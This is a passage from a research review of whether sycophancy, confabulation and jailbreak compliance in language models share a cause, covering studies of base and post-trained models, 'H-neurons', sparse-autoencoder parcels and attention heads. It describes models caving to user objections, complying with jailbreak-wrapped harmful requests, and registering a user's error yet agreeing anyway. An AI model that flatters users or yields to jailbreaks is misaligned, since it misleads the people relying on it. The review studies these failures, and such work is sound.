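*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares base and post-trained models from five families. The study added one of seven misleading cues to multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly. In one cue, the user suggests a wrong answer. In another, an invented earlier turn shows the assistant already choosing that answer. Other cues include irrelevant facts and worked examples with wrong labels.

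Their counts show that the base models in four of the families switched to the wrong answer in 0.3% to 7.6% of cases, while the post-trained models did so in 32% to 65%. These percentages include only cases in which the model either kept the right answer or switched to the one the cue pointed to. Qwen's rate fell from 54% in the base model to 24% after post-training. Its developers had used post-trained models to filter and generate some of the pretraining data, which may be why the base model behaves so unusually, though the comparison can't test this.

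In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) instead had several other models argue for the wrong answer. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training people most often blame for sycophancy. The researchers kept only questions from a humanities test on which a model gave the right answer a probability above 80%. They made 12 comparisons between base and post-trained models, covering four model families and three ways of presenting the arguments. In 10 of them, the base model gave way at least as often as the post-trained one on questions where both met that threshold.

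The table compares their results for arguments placed in the assistant's earlier turns with those for the two most similar cues from Gupta and colleagues. In each cell, the first figure is for the base model and the second is for the post-trained model.

| Family | User suggests an answer | Invented earlier answer | Three models argue in the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5%, 33.8% | 0.8%, 72.9% | 100.0%, 97.8% |
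| Gemma-2-9B | 1.8%, 14.2% | 0.5%, 38.4% | 56.9%, 49.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.4%, 36.6% | 3.3%, 66.6% | 96.3%, 100.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.2%, 43.4% | 8.6%, 98.7% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.4%, 13.2% | 94.7%, 27.7% | 92.1%, 43.2% |

The two studies agree surprisingly well on Qwen but differ sharply on Llama. The base Llama model almost never followed an invented earlier answer, but it always gave way to three arguments followed by a statement that all three models agreed.

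The studies measure different things. Gupta and colleagues record which letter the model ranks first. Kumarappan and Mujoo check whether the activations at layer 25 are closer to those typical of the wrong answer or the right one. Activations that carried no information about either answer would count as deference about half the time, so Gemma's 56.9% is weak evidence that the base model deferred. The figures for Llama, Mistral and Qwen are too high to be explained this way.

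The pressure differs too. Kumarappan and Mujoo didn't test base models against a single user, so we can learn little from their results about whether base models try to please one. Apparent consensus seems to matter more in their experiments. When all three models quoted in a user's message argued for a wrong answer, post-trained Llama gave way on 75.75% of questions, but it did so on only 5.25% when one of the three argued for the right answer. This difference looks more like the result of weighing evidence, if rather badly, than of flattery.

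Still, their results are evidence against the idea that human feedback creates all of this susceptibility. In Llama, the wrong answer overtook the right one at about the same depth in the base and post-trained models, around layer 17 of 32, which suggests that post-training kept a mechanism the model already had.

### Deferring and caving in

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a partial reconciliation. They tested 13 versions of models from five lineages and separated how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. The model's lead is

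log *p*(own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer),

and the push is the amount by which the claim shrinks that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 30%, a lead of 0.7 in log probability. After post-training, the probabilities are 95% and 2%, a lead of 3.9. A claim that shifts both models' leads by 1 toward the wrong answer would change the base model's answer but not the post-trained model's. In the models that Yao and colleagues tested, post-training multiplied the typical lead by about two to twenty, so counting changed answers can hide how much influence a claim has.

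Base models already defer to claims in the prompt, as measured by push, and they give more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, base models and their post-trained descendants agreed on which source got more weight in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this is hardly deference, though, because mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's recommendation.

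Caving in during a conversation is different. Yao and colleagues let the model answer, then told it they didn't think the answer was right, without giving a reason or an alternative. The three base models they could measure mostly kept their answers, except Qwen on the questions it was least sure of. Every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model, and released models did so on more than half of the questions they were least sure of. When the user named another answer, the post-trained models switched on 61% to 100% of questions, and several gave up answers they were sure of almost as readily as answers they were unsure of.

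So pretraining seems to produce deference to claims, and post-training seems to add caving in when a user objects. That would explain much of the dispute, but not all of it. Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models changed their answers less often than base models when a suggestion came before the question, while Gupta and colleagues found the reverse in most model families. Leads can't explain this difference, since both results count changed answers, but prompt format might. Gupta and colleagues had far fewer usable cases for base models (3,173 for Llama, compared with 12,686 after post-training), so those cases may not be typical.

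### Imitation or reward?

Post-training usually starts by giving the model example replies to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), then rewards the replies that raters prefer (preference training). If the reward for pleasing people were the main cause of sycophancy, sycophancy should increase mostly during preference training.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* measured sycophancy in three open models on three benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning alone brought each model to at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. On a test of social advice that measures behaviors such as needless validation, scores rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after fine-tuning.

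In the same study, caving in appears to start earlier in training than Yao and colleagues suggest. The base models abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases, more often than after fine-tuning. However, the rebuttals escalated from plain disagreement to arguments with citations, and a base model may simply predict that a speaker will concede to a detailed rebuttal. The base models also produced more malformed replies, which the researchers had to filter out.

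Other results point to fine-tuning. In OLMo-2, Gupta and colleagues found that misleading cues changed 5.3% of correct answers in the base model and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues found that models in the Tülu 3 lineage caved in to a bare objection most often after fine-tuning, and that preference training reduced this. In OLMo-2, they found that caving in increased at every stage.

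Human preferences could still contribute to sycophancy. Developers often generate fine-tuning examples with models that have already had preference training, so the examples could pass on a tendency to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also argues that preference training strengthens sycophancy, which could be true of some models even if the tendency begins earlier. Still, a model can pick up most of its sycophancy by copying agreeable replies, before anyone rewards it for pleasing a user.

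None of these experiments tested jailbreaks at the same stages. Jailbreaks would appear with post-training anyway, because they need refusals to get around, so the fact that caving in shares that stage is weak evidence of a shared cause. Even the cues that Gupta and colleagues studied, which mostly gained their influence in post-training, didn't end up sharing one internal direction. The directions for following a user's suggestion and for sticking to an invented earlier answer had a cosine similarity (on a scale from −1 to 1) of only 0.40 in Gemma, 0.12 in Mistral and −0.25 in Llama, where they pointed somewhat opposite ways.

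## Do the same neurons drive all three failures?

Gao and colleagues report that a small set of neurons in each of six open models seems to affect confabulation, sycophancy and jailbreaks alike. They picked out neurons whose activity predicts false answers to trivia questions. When they amplified those neurons, the models generally accepted more false premises, gave up more correct answers and fulfilled more harmful requests. We might not expect this overlap if even two kinds of misleading cue can work through different directions.

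This is the most direct evidence for a single defect. Other researchers have since confirmed that such neurons predict false answers. But no follow-up seems to have repeated the tests of sycophancy and jailbreaks, and the original tests lack an important control.

### Finding the neurons

Gao and colleagues started from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without saying "I don't know". This selection removes lucky guesses and slips, but like TruthfulQA, it doesn't separate confabulation from learned mistakes.

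GPT-4o then marked the words in each reply that stated the fact, so that the analysis could treat phrases such as "the answer is" separately. For each token, the researchers calculated how much each neuron contributed to the output of its MLP block:

*c*ⱼ = ‖*z*ⱼ *w*ⱼ‖ / ‖*W*down *z*‖,

where *z*ⱼ is the activity of neuron *j* and *w*ⱼ is its column of *W*down. They averaged this over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens. The measure is always positive, so it captures how hard a neuron pushes the residual stream but not in which direction.

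The last step was a logistic regression that predicts from these contributions whether an answer is false. It gives each neuron a weight *θ*ⱼ and minimizes

prediction error + *λ* Σ|*θ*ⱼ|.

The second term, an L1 penalty, forces most weights to exactly zero. Only answer tokens from false replies counted as positive cases. The negative cases were answer tokens from true replies and non-answer tokens from both kinds of reply. A neuron that is active whenever the model states a fact or forms a sentence should therefore not get a positive weight.

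Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. They make up at most 0.35 per thousand neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, they make up 0.02 per thousand, or about nine of the model's 459,000 neurons.

The researchers tested the classifier on new answers, half of them false, and compared it with a classifier built on the same number of random neurons. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy with random neurons first, then with H-neurons.

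| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.7%, 78.4% | 59.4%, 75.5% | 80.9%, 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 61.1%, 81.0% | 52.8%, 69.5% | 57.4%, 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0%, 76.9% | 56.0%, 71.0% | 56.9%, 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2%, 83.6% | 61.8%, 72.0% | 58.2%, 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1%, 70.1% | 52.9%, 66.0% | 50.6%, 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4%, 82.7% | 66.9%, 74.3% | 69.6%, 96.7% |

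The last column matters most here because asking who makes a nonexistent medicine is a clean test of confabulation. H-neurons did very well on it in four of the six models, but in Llama-3.1-8B they did worse than both random neurons and chance. That result is an exception to Gao and colleagues' claim that H-neurons outperform random neurons in every model and setting.

The high scores are also less impressive than they look, because random neurons in Mistral-7B reached 80.9% on invented entities. The acceptable replies in that test are presumably admissions of ignorance, which differ so much from a made-up company name that the activity of many neurons could probably distinguish the two.

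The TriviaQA questions that a model always gets right are probably about better-known things than those it always gets wrong, so H-neurons may partly detect obscure subjects. Kazei's comparison with classifiers given only the question would help test this, but Gao and colleagues compared H-neurons only with random neurons.

### Scaling the neurons

Gao and colleagues suggest that when a model doesn't know the answer to a question, it answers anyway because the user expects it to, much as people sometimes lie to be agreeable. If H-neurons drive this tendency, changing their activity should also affect behaviour unrelated to missing knowledge.

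To test this, the researchers scaled the H-neurons by a factor *α*, from 0 (off) through 1 (normal) to 3, and measured how often the model complied in four tests. The last column of the table gives the likely result if scaling only damaged the model, and is not from their paper.

| Test | What counts as compliance | Likely effect of damage |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA: a question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers | Answering without correcting the premise | More compliance, because the model misses the error |
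| FaithEval: a passage with made-up facts, then a question about it | Choosing the answer that the passage supports | Less compliance, because the model reads less well |
| Sycophancy: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after a correct answer | Changing to a wrong answer | More compliance, because the model loses track of the answer |
| Jailbreak: 390 forbidden questions, each inside a jailbreak prompt | Giving harmful information, as judged by GPT-4o | Unclear, because both refusals and instructions may get worse |

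Compliance generally rose with *α* in all four tests. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If the slopes are in percentage points per unit of *α*, raising *α* from 0 to 3 adds about nine points of compliance in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones.

Switching the neurons off would do little to repair the model, because it only moves *α* from 1 to 0, which would reduce compliance by two or three points on average. A jailbreak rate of 40% measured on 390 prompts has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a change that small would be hard to detect in one model. Gao and colleagues also say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough for effective control.

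The trend also has exceptions. In Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, sycophancy rose and then fell as *α* increased. Some models' compliance with false premises and harmful requests dipped at intermediate values. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push the model's activations outside their normal range. That is plausible, but if so, the results at *α* = 3 would be a poor guide to how the model normally works.

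Gao and colleagues tested whether H-neurons exist before post-training by applying each post-trained model's classifier to the corresponding base model. The classifiers beat chance in all six base models, with an AUROC above 0.86 on TriviaQA for both Mistral models. In most of the models, post-training also changed the weights of H-neurons less than those of typical neurons. But the researchers didn't scale the neurons in base models, so we don't know whether the link with compliance also predates post-training.

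### What the scaling tests leave open

Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for detection but report no such control for the four compliance tests. Tripling the activations of any equally small set of neurons might therefore have had the same effect.

They also don't report how scaling affects general ability. They chose *λ* partly by how well the model performed on TriviaQA with the selected neurons switched off, which should favour neurons the model can do without. But this covers only one kind of question and doesn't show what happens when the neurons are three times as active.

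The FaithEval result is some evidence that damage isn't the whole explanation. A damaged model should be worse at finding the answer that a passage supports, yet amplification made the models choose that answer more often. But the prompt includes an instruction to answer from the passage, so choosing that answer is arguably correct. Amplification may only have made the models more likely to follow instructions.

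Such readiness would explain the results of all four tests, and would also make a model more likely to answer ordinary questions. Whether it is a defect depends on what else changes when it is weakened. If the model also stopped answering questions it knew the answers to or helping with harmless requests, Gao and colleagues would have found something closer to its general willingness to respond. They did not report measuring either effect.

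A more basic gap is that none of the four tests measures how often the model gives false answers to ordinary factual questions. FalseQA comes closest, but a model can accept a false premise even when it has the relevant knowledge. The researchers found the neurons by studying hallucination and then showed that they affect other behaviour, so the claim that the same neurons drive all three failures still needs evidence that they drive hallucination.

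In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested this directly by selecting H-neurons separately for six kinds of task and scaling them in three models, using 200 new questions per task. Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by only 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activity lowered it by 0.06 points. Neither change was statistically significant, and scaling random neurons also had almost no effect.

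Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for medical questions in *Readable but Not Controllable*. They could detect wrong answers in four models with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86, but changing the neurons most associated with hallucination did not work meaningfully better than changing random ones across 16 model-dataset combinations.

These results weaken the case for H-neurons as a cause of hallucination, but they don't refute the over-compliance explanation. Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including wrong judgments about the tone of financial news or the safety of computer code. The medical tests also rely heavily on questions with a fixed set of answers. A model that has to choose an option can't easily admit that it doesn't know, so a drop in compliance would be hard to detect. Questions about invented footballers would be a better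 test.

### Why the regression picks some neurons and not others

Even if H-neurons carry a real signal, the particular neurons on the list may be there almost by accident. Suppose two neurons have nearly identical contributions, *x*₁ ≈ *x*₂, and the best prediction needs a total weight of 2. The regression could give all of it to one neuron or split it evenly, and the predictions would be practically the same:

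| Weights | L1 penalty: \|*θ*₁\| + \|*θ*₂\| | L2 penalty: *θ*₁² + *θ*₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same whichever neuron gets the weight, so small accidents in the data determine the choice, and the other neuron often ends up with zero. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, favours an even split. A short list of neurons from an L1 regression can therefore predict well even though many other lists would predict just as well.

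*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this had happened. The researchers repeated the search, with some changes, in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family, using three sets of factual questions. Detection worked for every combination of model and question set, though not equally well. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on biomedical questions and only 0.628 on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

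They say their detection results exceed the original ones on the first two datasets, but they compare two different quantities, the AUROC's margin over chance and a difference in accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which gives true and false answers equal weight, allows a fairer comparison with the original figures for the same model. By that measure, detection was much better on biomedical questions (91.6% versus 71.0% originally) but worse on TriviaQA (71.2% versus 76.9%).

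The neurons themselves were much less stable than the detection:

- Across the three datasets, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma had a correlation above 0.7, in size, with at least one neuron that the regression had left out.
- When the researchers resampled the training data and searched again, the average overlap between the selected sets was 0.45 to 0.69. This is the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set, so two sets of ten with an overlap of 0.47 would share six or seven.
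- With an L2 penalty instead, the top-ranked neurons included only 10% of the original selection for TriviaQA, 25% for biomedical questions and none for NQ-Open.

The neurons identified also differed between datasets. The TriviaQA and biomedical sets shared four neurons, far more than the 0.0002 expected by chance, but no neuron appeared in all three sets. The biomedical and NQ-Open sets had none in common, yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open detected false biomedical answers with an AUROC of 0.809. This suggests that the information is spread across many neurons, any of which can replace others.

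Vankadaru and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method. In the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, their best classifier had an AUROC of 0.863 and one built on 500 random neurons had 0.859. Choosing neurons carefully helped mainly when the classifier could use fewer than about 50.

This sharing seems to have limits. Vaddi and Vaddi found that classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the kind of task they were trained on but only 0.563 on other kinds. In one model, a classifier trained on code errors had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, much worse than chance. The two studies are consistent if false answers to factual questions share a signal that other kinds of error lack. In that case, there could still be a common signal of confabulation, but not one that covers every sort of mistake.

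The over-compliance explanation is still possible, because a group of correlated neurons could carry the tendency as well as nine special ones. But the correlation makes the scaling experiments harder to interpret. Two neurons can be active at the same times but push the residual stream in different directions, and the contribution measure ignores direction. If one of them weakens refusals and the other doesn't, the regression's nearly arbitrary choice between them could determine whether H-neurons appear to cause jailbreaks. Scaling only the selected neuron might also understate the effect of the whole group.

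### Does suppressing the neurons make answers worse?

Cavus and colleagues also switched off the selected neurons. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% for Gemma on TriviaQA, and from 48.6% to 47.7% for MedGemma on biomedical questions. If these neurons caused hallucination, we might expect accuracy to rise.

The researchers seem to overstate their case when they treat the drops as evidence that H-neurons have an effect that random neurons don't. Their significance test compares the model with and without its H-neurons, but doesn't compare H-neurons with random ones. When they intervened on random neurons from the same layers, accuracy in Gemma fell to 48.2%, more than half the drop from suppressing H-neurons. In MedGemma it rose to 50.4%, a rise twice as large as the drop from suppressing H-neurons. Doubling the activity of H-neurons also lowered accuracy, to 49.0% in Gemma and 46.7% in MedGemma.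 Small losses from both suppressing and doubling H-neuron activity look at least as much like mild damage to the model as like control over hallucination.

Accuracy is the wrong measure for this question because it counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Suppose a model is tested on 500 questions, and suppression makes it abstain on 12 that it had guessed correctly and 50 that it had guessed wrongly. Its accuracy would fall by 2.4 points, even though it gave no new false answers and its hallucinations fell by ten points. The over-compliance hypothesis predicts roughly this pattern, and these results can't distinguish it from damage.

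The same flaw affects how the researchers labelled their training data. They counted a refusal as incorrect and labelled a question as hallucinated if none of the ten replies matched the right answer. A question that the model declined all ten times would therefore be labelled as hallucinated, whereas Gao and colleagues excluded such cases. Some of the selected neurons may partly predict abstention, which is close to the opposite of over-compliance.

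Cavus and colleagues provide good evidence against treating the H-neurons as a unique set, but they didn't test sycophancy or jailbreaks, so their study doesn't show whether hallucination shares a cause with those two failures. They also acknowledge that they didn't check whether their interventions reduced the models' general ability.

### Distinct signatures for distinct failures

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares all three behaviours. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of Gemma2-2B into features. They grouped features that respond to similar tasks into 270 "parcels", named by analogy with regions of the brain. Another language model described each parcel from the text that activated it most, so names such as "Legal-Moral Evaluation" are interpretations. However, the researchers found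 that changing a parcel's activity tended to shift the output in the expected way.

They then compared parcel activity in good and bad replies. Parcels for legal and moral evaluation were more active when the model refused harmful requests, while parcels for illicit behaviour and concrete actions were more active when it complied. Non-sycophantic replies had more activity in parcels for social norms, and sycophantic ones had more in parcels for clarifying uncertainty and recognizing pride.

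Based on these patterns, Sun and colleagues see hallucination as a problem with how the model retrieves and checks information, and sycophancy and refusal failure as problems with how it controls its output. To test this, they had a language model classify the parcels as related to belief or to control. Good and bad factual answers differed more in the belief parcels, while for the other two failures, the larger differences were in the control parcels. When they grouped parcels into broader capabilities, the difference was no longer significant for sycophancy or refusal failure.

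If this division is right, over-compliance might link sycophancy with jailbreaks but not with hallucination. But the signatures overlap more than the division suggests. Legal-Moral Evaluation was more active when the model refused harmful requests and when it resisted sycophancy, although the difference was over 20 times as large for refusals. A capability labelled "verification" was more active in truthful answers and in replies that resisted sycophancy.

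Hallucination has no single signature. A parcel for identifying countries was more active in false answers on TruthfulQA, where many questions invite answers based on a popular myth, but more active in true answers on direct factual questions. These two kinds of hallucination might also count as separate defects by the standard that separates hallucination from sycophancy.

The test material may explain part of the separation. The detailed sycophancy analysis used feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, not objections to factual answers such as Canberra. A parcel that retrieves geographical facts contributes little to feedback on a poem, whether that feedback is honest or flattering. Comparing good and bad replies within each dataset controls for some of the difference in material, but it can't reveal a shared mechanism that the material doesn't activate.

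The refusal analysis doesn't really test jailbreaks either, because it used plain harmful requests. Sun and colleagues also describe Gemma2-2B as a base model, so it had not gone through the post-training that normally teaches refusal. The failures they studied may have occurred more because the model lacked a safeguard than because the prompts bypassed one.

The detectors detected refusal failure almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.992, compared with 0.685 and 0.646 for two kinds of sycophancy. But they used activity measured while the model was writing its reply, and a refusal contains very different words from a set of instructions. A detector could score well just by distinguishing those two kinds of text.

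Changing the parcels had equally uneven effects. On one set of harmful requests, it raised refusals from 38.3% to 98.6%. That set contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored just as well. The sycophancy rate fell by only about two points, for instance from 28.4% to 26.4% on factual questions.

The researchers chose different parcels for each failure, so this contrast doesn't show that the failures are independent. They don't report testing whether changing the refusal parcels also affects sycophancy or hallucination, which would be the most direct test of a common defect.

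### What would decide between these accounts

Researchers could start by finding the relevant neurons separately for each failure in the same model. Gao and colleagues searched only for neurons linked to hallucination, so they couldn't compare their list with one for sycophancy or jailbreaks. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) shows that a search can also start from sycophancy. It used sparse autoencoder features to tell sycophantic replies from others with 93% to 100% accuracy, then traced those features back to neurons. An L1 regression chooses almost arbitrarily among correlated neurons, so two lists with no neuron in common might still come from the same correlated groups. Researchers should therefore compare these groups rather than individual neurons.

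Overlap alone wouldn't settle the matter, so the next step would be to suppress each set in turn and measure all three failures. For the neurons found through hallucination, the competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Made-up answers | Giving in to objections | Jailbreaks | Known answers and harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One over-compliance signal | Fewer | Less often | Fewer | Little change |
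| General willingness to respond | Fewer | Unclear | Fewer | Model declines more often |
| Damage to the model | Unclear | More often | Unclear | More mistakes |
| Separate mechanisms | Fewer | No change | No change | Little change |

If suppression had the mixed result of reducing made-up answers but increasing jailbreaks, as steering towards truth did for Mahmoud and colleagues, the failures would share neurons, but those neurons would not encode over-compliance. The experiment would also need to count abstentions separately from false answers and use questions that let the model abstain.

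The control neurons need to be chosen carefully. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) offers a useful example. It suppressed random sets of neurons of the same size in five trials and checked that the output still had a valid format, which it did at least 97% of the time in every condition. However, valid formatting is weak evidence of competence. Most random neurons also contribute very little to the output, so a fair comparison would use neurons from the same layers as the H-neurons and with similar contributions. Otherwise, H-neurons might have larger effects just because they contribute more to the output.

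The quickest useful experiment would be to repeat Gao and colleagues' four compliance tests with such neurons. If tripling their activity raises compliance just as much, H-neurons have no special effect to explain. If it doesn't, the case for a shared signal becomes much stronger, even if the nine neurons in Llama are only a few of the many that carry it.

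## Does a sycophantic model know that the user is wrong?

When a user insists that Australia's capital is Sydney and the model agrees, it may still "know" that the user is wrong, but only in the limited sense that its activations mark the claim as false. Manav Pandey calls this "registered-but-overridden" in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. The alternative is blind agreement, in which nothing inside the model distinguishes the user's error from a true claim.

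The answer matters for the single-defect idea. A model that invents a footballer's career has no correct answer to override, so if sycophantic models do detect the errors they agree with, sycophancy and confabulation start from different states of knowledge. They could then share only the step that turns either state into a compliant reply. A similar question arises for jailbreaks, where a model might recognize the harm and comply anyway. There is fairly good evidence that models often recognize a false claim as false, but it is less clear that they have the right answer available when they agree.

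### Finding a truth direction

Researchers first need to know what falsehood looks like in the activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave models simple true and false statements, mostly about things like cities and the meanings of Spanish words, and recorded the residual stream at the end of each sentence. They then subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones:

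*θ* = *μ*true − *μ*false.

The result, *θ*, is a truth direction. The score for a new activation *x* is the dot product *θ·x*, and a higher score means the model represents the statement as more like the true ones.

Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, making a statement true added (2, 0) to it, and each unit of some unrelated property, such as how common the words are, added (1, 1). Three false statements with 0, 2 and 4 units of that property would lie at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and their true counterparts at (2, 0), (4, 2) and (6, 4). The false statements average (2, 2) and the true ones average (4, 2), so the difference *θ* is (2, 0), exactly what making a statement true adds.

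Logistic regression would find (1, −1) instead, because every true statement scores 2 along that direction and every false one scores 0, whereas the scores along *θ* overlap. But adding (1, −1) to a false statement also removes one unit of the unrelated property when it makes the statement true. A direction that classifies better can therefore be a worse guide to how the model represents truth.

Marks and Tegmark saw this difference in LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model. They found directions using statements about cities, then added them to the activations for false statements about Spanish words. Adding the difference-of-averages direction moved the model 85% of the way to treating those statements as true, compared with 33% for the logistic regression direction.

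Plausibility alone can't explain these directions. LLaMA-2-70B, a larger model from the same family, rates "France" as the most likely country to complete "The city of Paris is not in", even though that makes the sentence false. But all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the directions might represent what people commonly believe rather than what is true.

### Heads that respond to false claims

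Pandey looked for the attention heads that respond to falsehood, with and without a user behind it. In one set of prompts, the user states a belief about a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the model has to judge whether a bare statement is true or false. The two sets cover different facts. A head's importance for each task is

‖*o*wrong − *o*right‖,

where *o*wrong and *o*right are the head's average outputs for prompts containing a wrong answer and a right one.

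Pandey compared the top √*N* heads for the two tasks in twelve open models from five companies, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The median overlap was 67%. It was lowest in Phi-4, at 40%, and highest in Gemma-2-2B, where the tasks shared 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. General-purpose heads explain only part of this overlap, because it fell to 5 of 15 when Pandey replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma with one that required no judgment of correctness.

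The paper calls the true-or-false task "factual lying", which is confusing because the model is only judging statements. Pandey also tested ordinary lying by telling seven models to be dishonest and assert something false. Between 25% and 74% of the top heads for that task were also top heads for sycophancy.

Two tasks could use the same heads but connect them differently, so Pandey also used path patching. Pandey ran the model on one prompt with a right claim and one with a wrong claim, then repeated the second run, replacing what one head passes to one later head with its value from the first run. The effect on the final answer shows how much that connection matters. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections correlated at 0.993 between sycophancy and judging statements. In Phi-4, the correlations across the three tasks ranged from 0.988 to 0.995.

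The overlap varies between models. Pandey also ranked individual heads in three smaller models by the effect of replacing their output, which is a more direct test of what the heads do. By this measure, the overlap was 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* raises a more basic objection. Pandey compared prompts with wrong opinions to prompts with right ones, so the prompts differ only in whether the opinion is true. Heads found this way probably respond to whether a claim is true, regardless of who states it. That makes the overlap less surprising, but we would still expect it if the model registers the user's error. The overlap does little to explain why the model then agrees.

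### Silencing the heads

In Gemma-2-2B, setting the shared heads' output to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore help this model avoid sycophancy. Their use in both tasks is more like a shared safeguard than a shared defect, so the overlap can't count as evidence for a common tendency to comply.

Pandey repeated the test in other models and compared the shared heads with random heads with output weights of the same size. Gao and colleagues' experiments with H-neurons lacked this kind of control. The table shows how far each intervention moved the model's scores toward agreement. Negative numbers mean less agreement.

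| Model | Shared heads silenced | Effect of shared heads | Effect of matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 |

In five of the six models, silencing the shared heads made agreement more likely, though in Mistral-7B the effect was hardly larger than that of silencing random heads. The sixth model, Qwen3-8B, had agreed with every wrong belief in the test, and silencing the shared heads cut this by 61 percentage points. The same kind of head seems to promote agreement in that model, and it isn't clear why.

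The Gemma result is also odd. If these heads carry the signal that a statement is false, the model should get worse at judging statements without them, but it didn't. Perhaps other heads can replace them when no user is involved. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. That may be right, but it would mean that the heads are essential for deference and dispensable for judging statements, so the two tasks would share them in a weaker sense than the path-patching correlations suggest.

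Gemma also resisted most of the wrong beliefs, so its average response to them might come mainly from cases in which it resisted. Evidence that a model registers an error and agrees anyway has to come from cases in which it agrees. Qwen3-8B is more useful here because it always agreed. Pandey trained a probe on its activations to tell wrong beliefs from right ones, and the probe then distinguished false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.85. This is probably the paper's best evidence that a model can register an error and still agree. Yet the same model scored only 50% when asked to judge statements, which is no better than guessing if half of them were true. It barely used the information in its activations, even when no user had stated a belief.

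### Training that leaves the heads in place

Meta built Llama-3.3-70B from the same base model as Llama-3.1-70B but changed the post-training. According to Pandey, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

Pandey also removed what the paper calls the sycophancy direction from each model's activations. The name is misleading, because the direction is the average difference between the activations for wrong and right opinions. Removing it therefore deletes much of the information that the user is wrong. Sycophancy rose by 10.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1, by 27 points in Llama 3.3, and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B. The larger increase in Llama 3.3 than in Llama 3.1 suggests that the new post-training made the model rely more on that information.

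Pandey found a similar result in a controlled experiment that trained two small models on 1,000 pairs of replies, in which the preferred reply corrected a user who was wrong or agreed with one who was right. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. But a probe trained on users' beliefs still recognized false statements about as well as before, with its AUROC changing by at most 0.026. Training on the same prompts with shuffled preferences changed the AUROC by no more than 0.002.

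Pandey describes alignment training as masking a circuit that it fails to remove, and warns that some prompts might bring the sycophancy back. That would be a concern if the heads produced sycophancy, but if they mostly help models notice errors, good training should leave them in place and use them better. Further training can also make a model more sycophantic without disturbing them. Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B with additional preference training, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original, yet its heads' importance for the two tasks was just as closely correlated. The presence of shared heads is therefore a poor indicator of how sycophantic a model is.

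### Is there a right answer to override?

A model could register that Sydney is not Australia's capital without having the correct answer, Canberra, available. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the right answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there.

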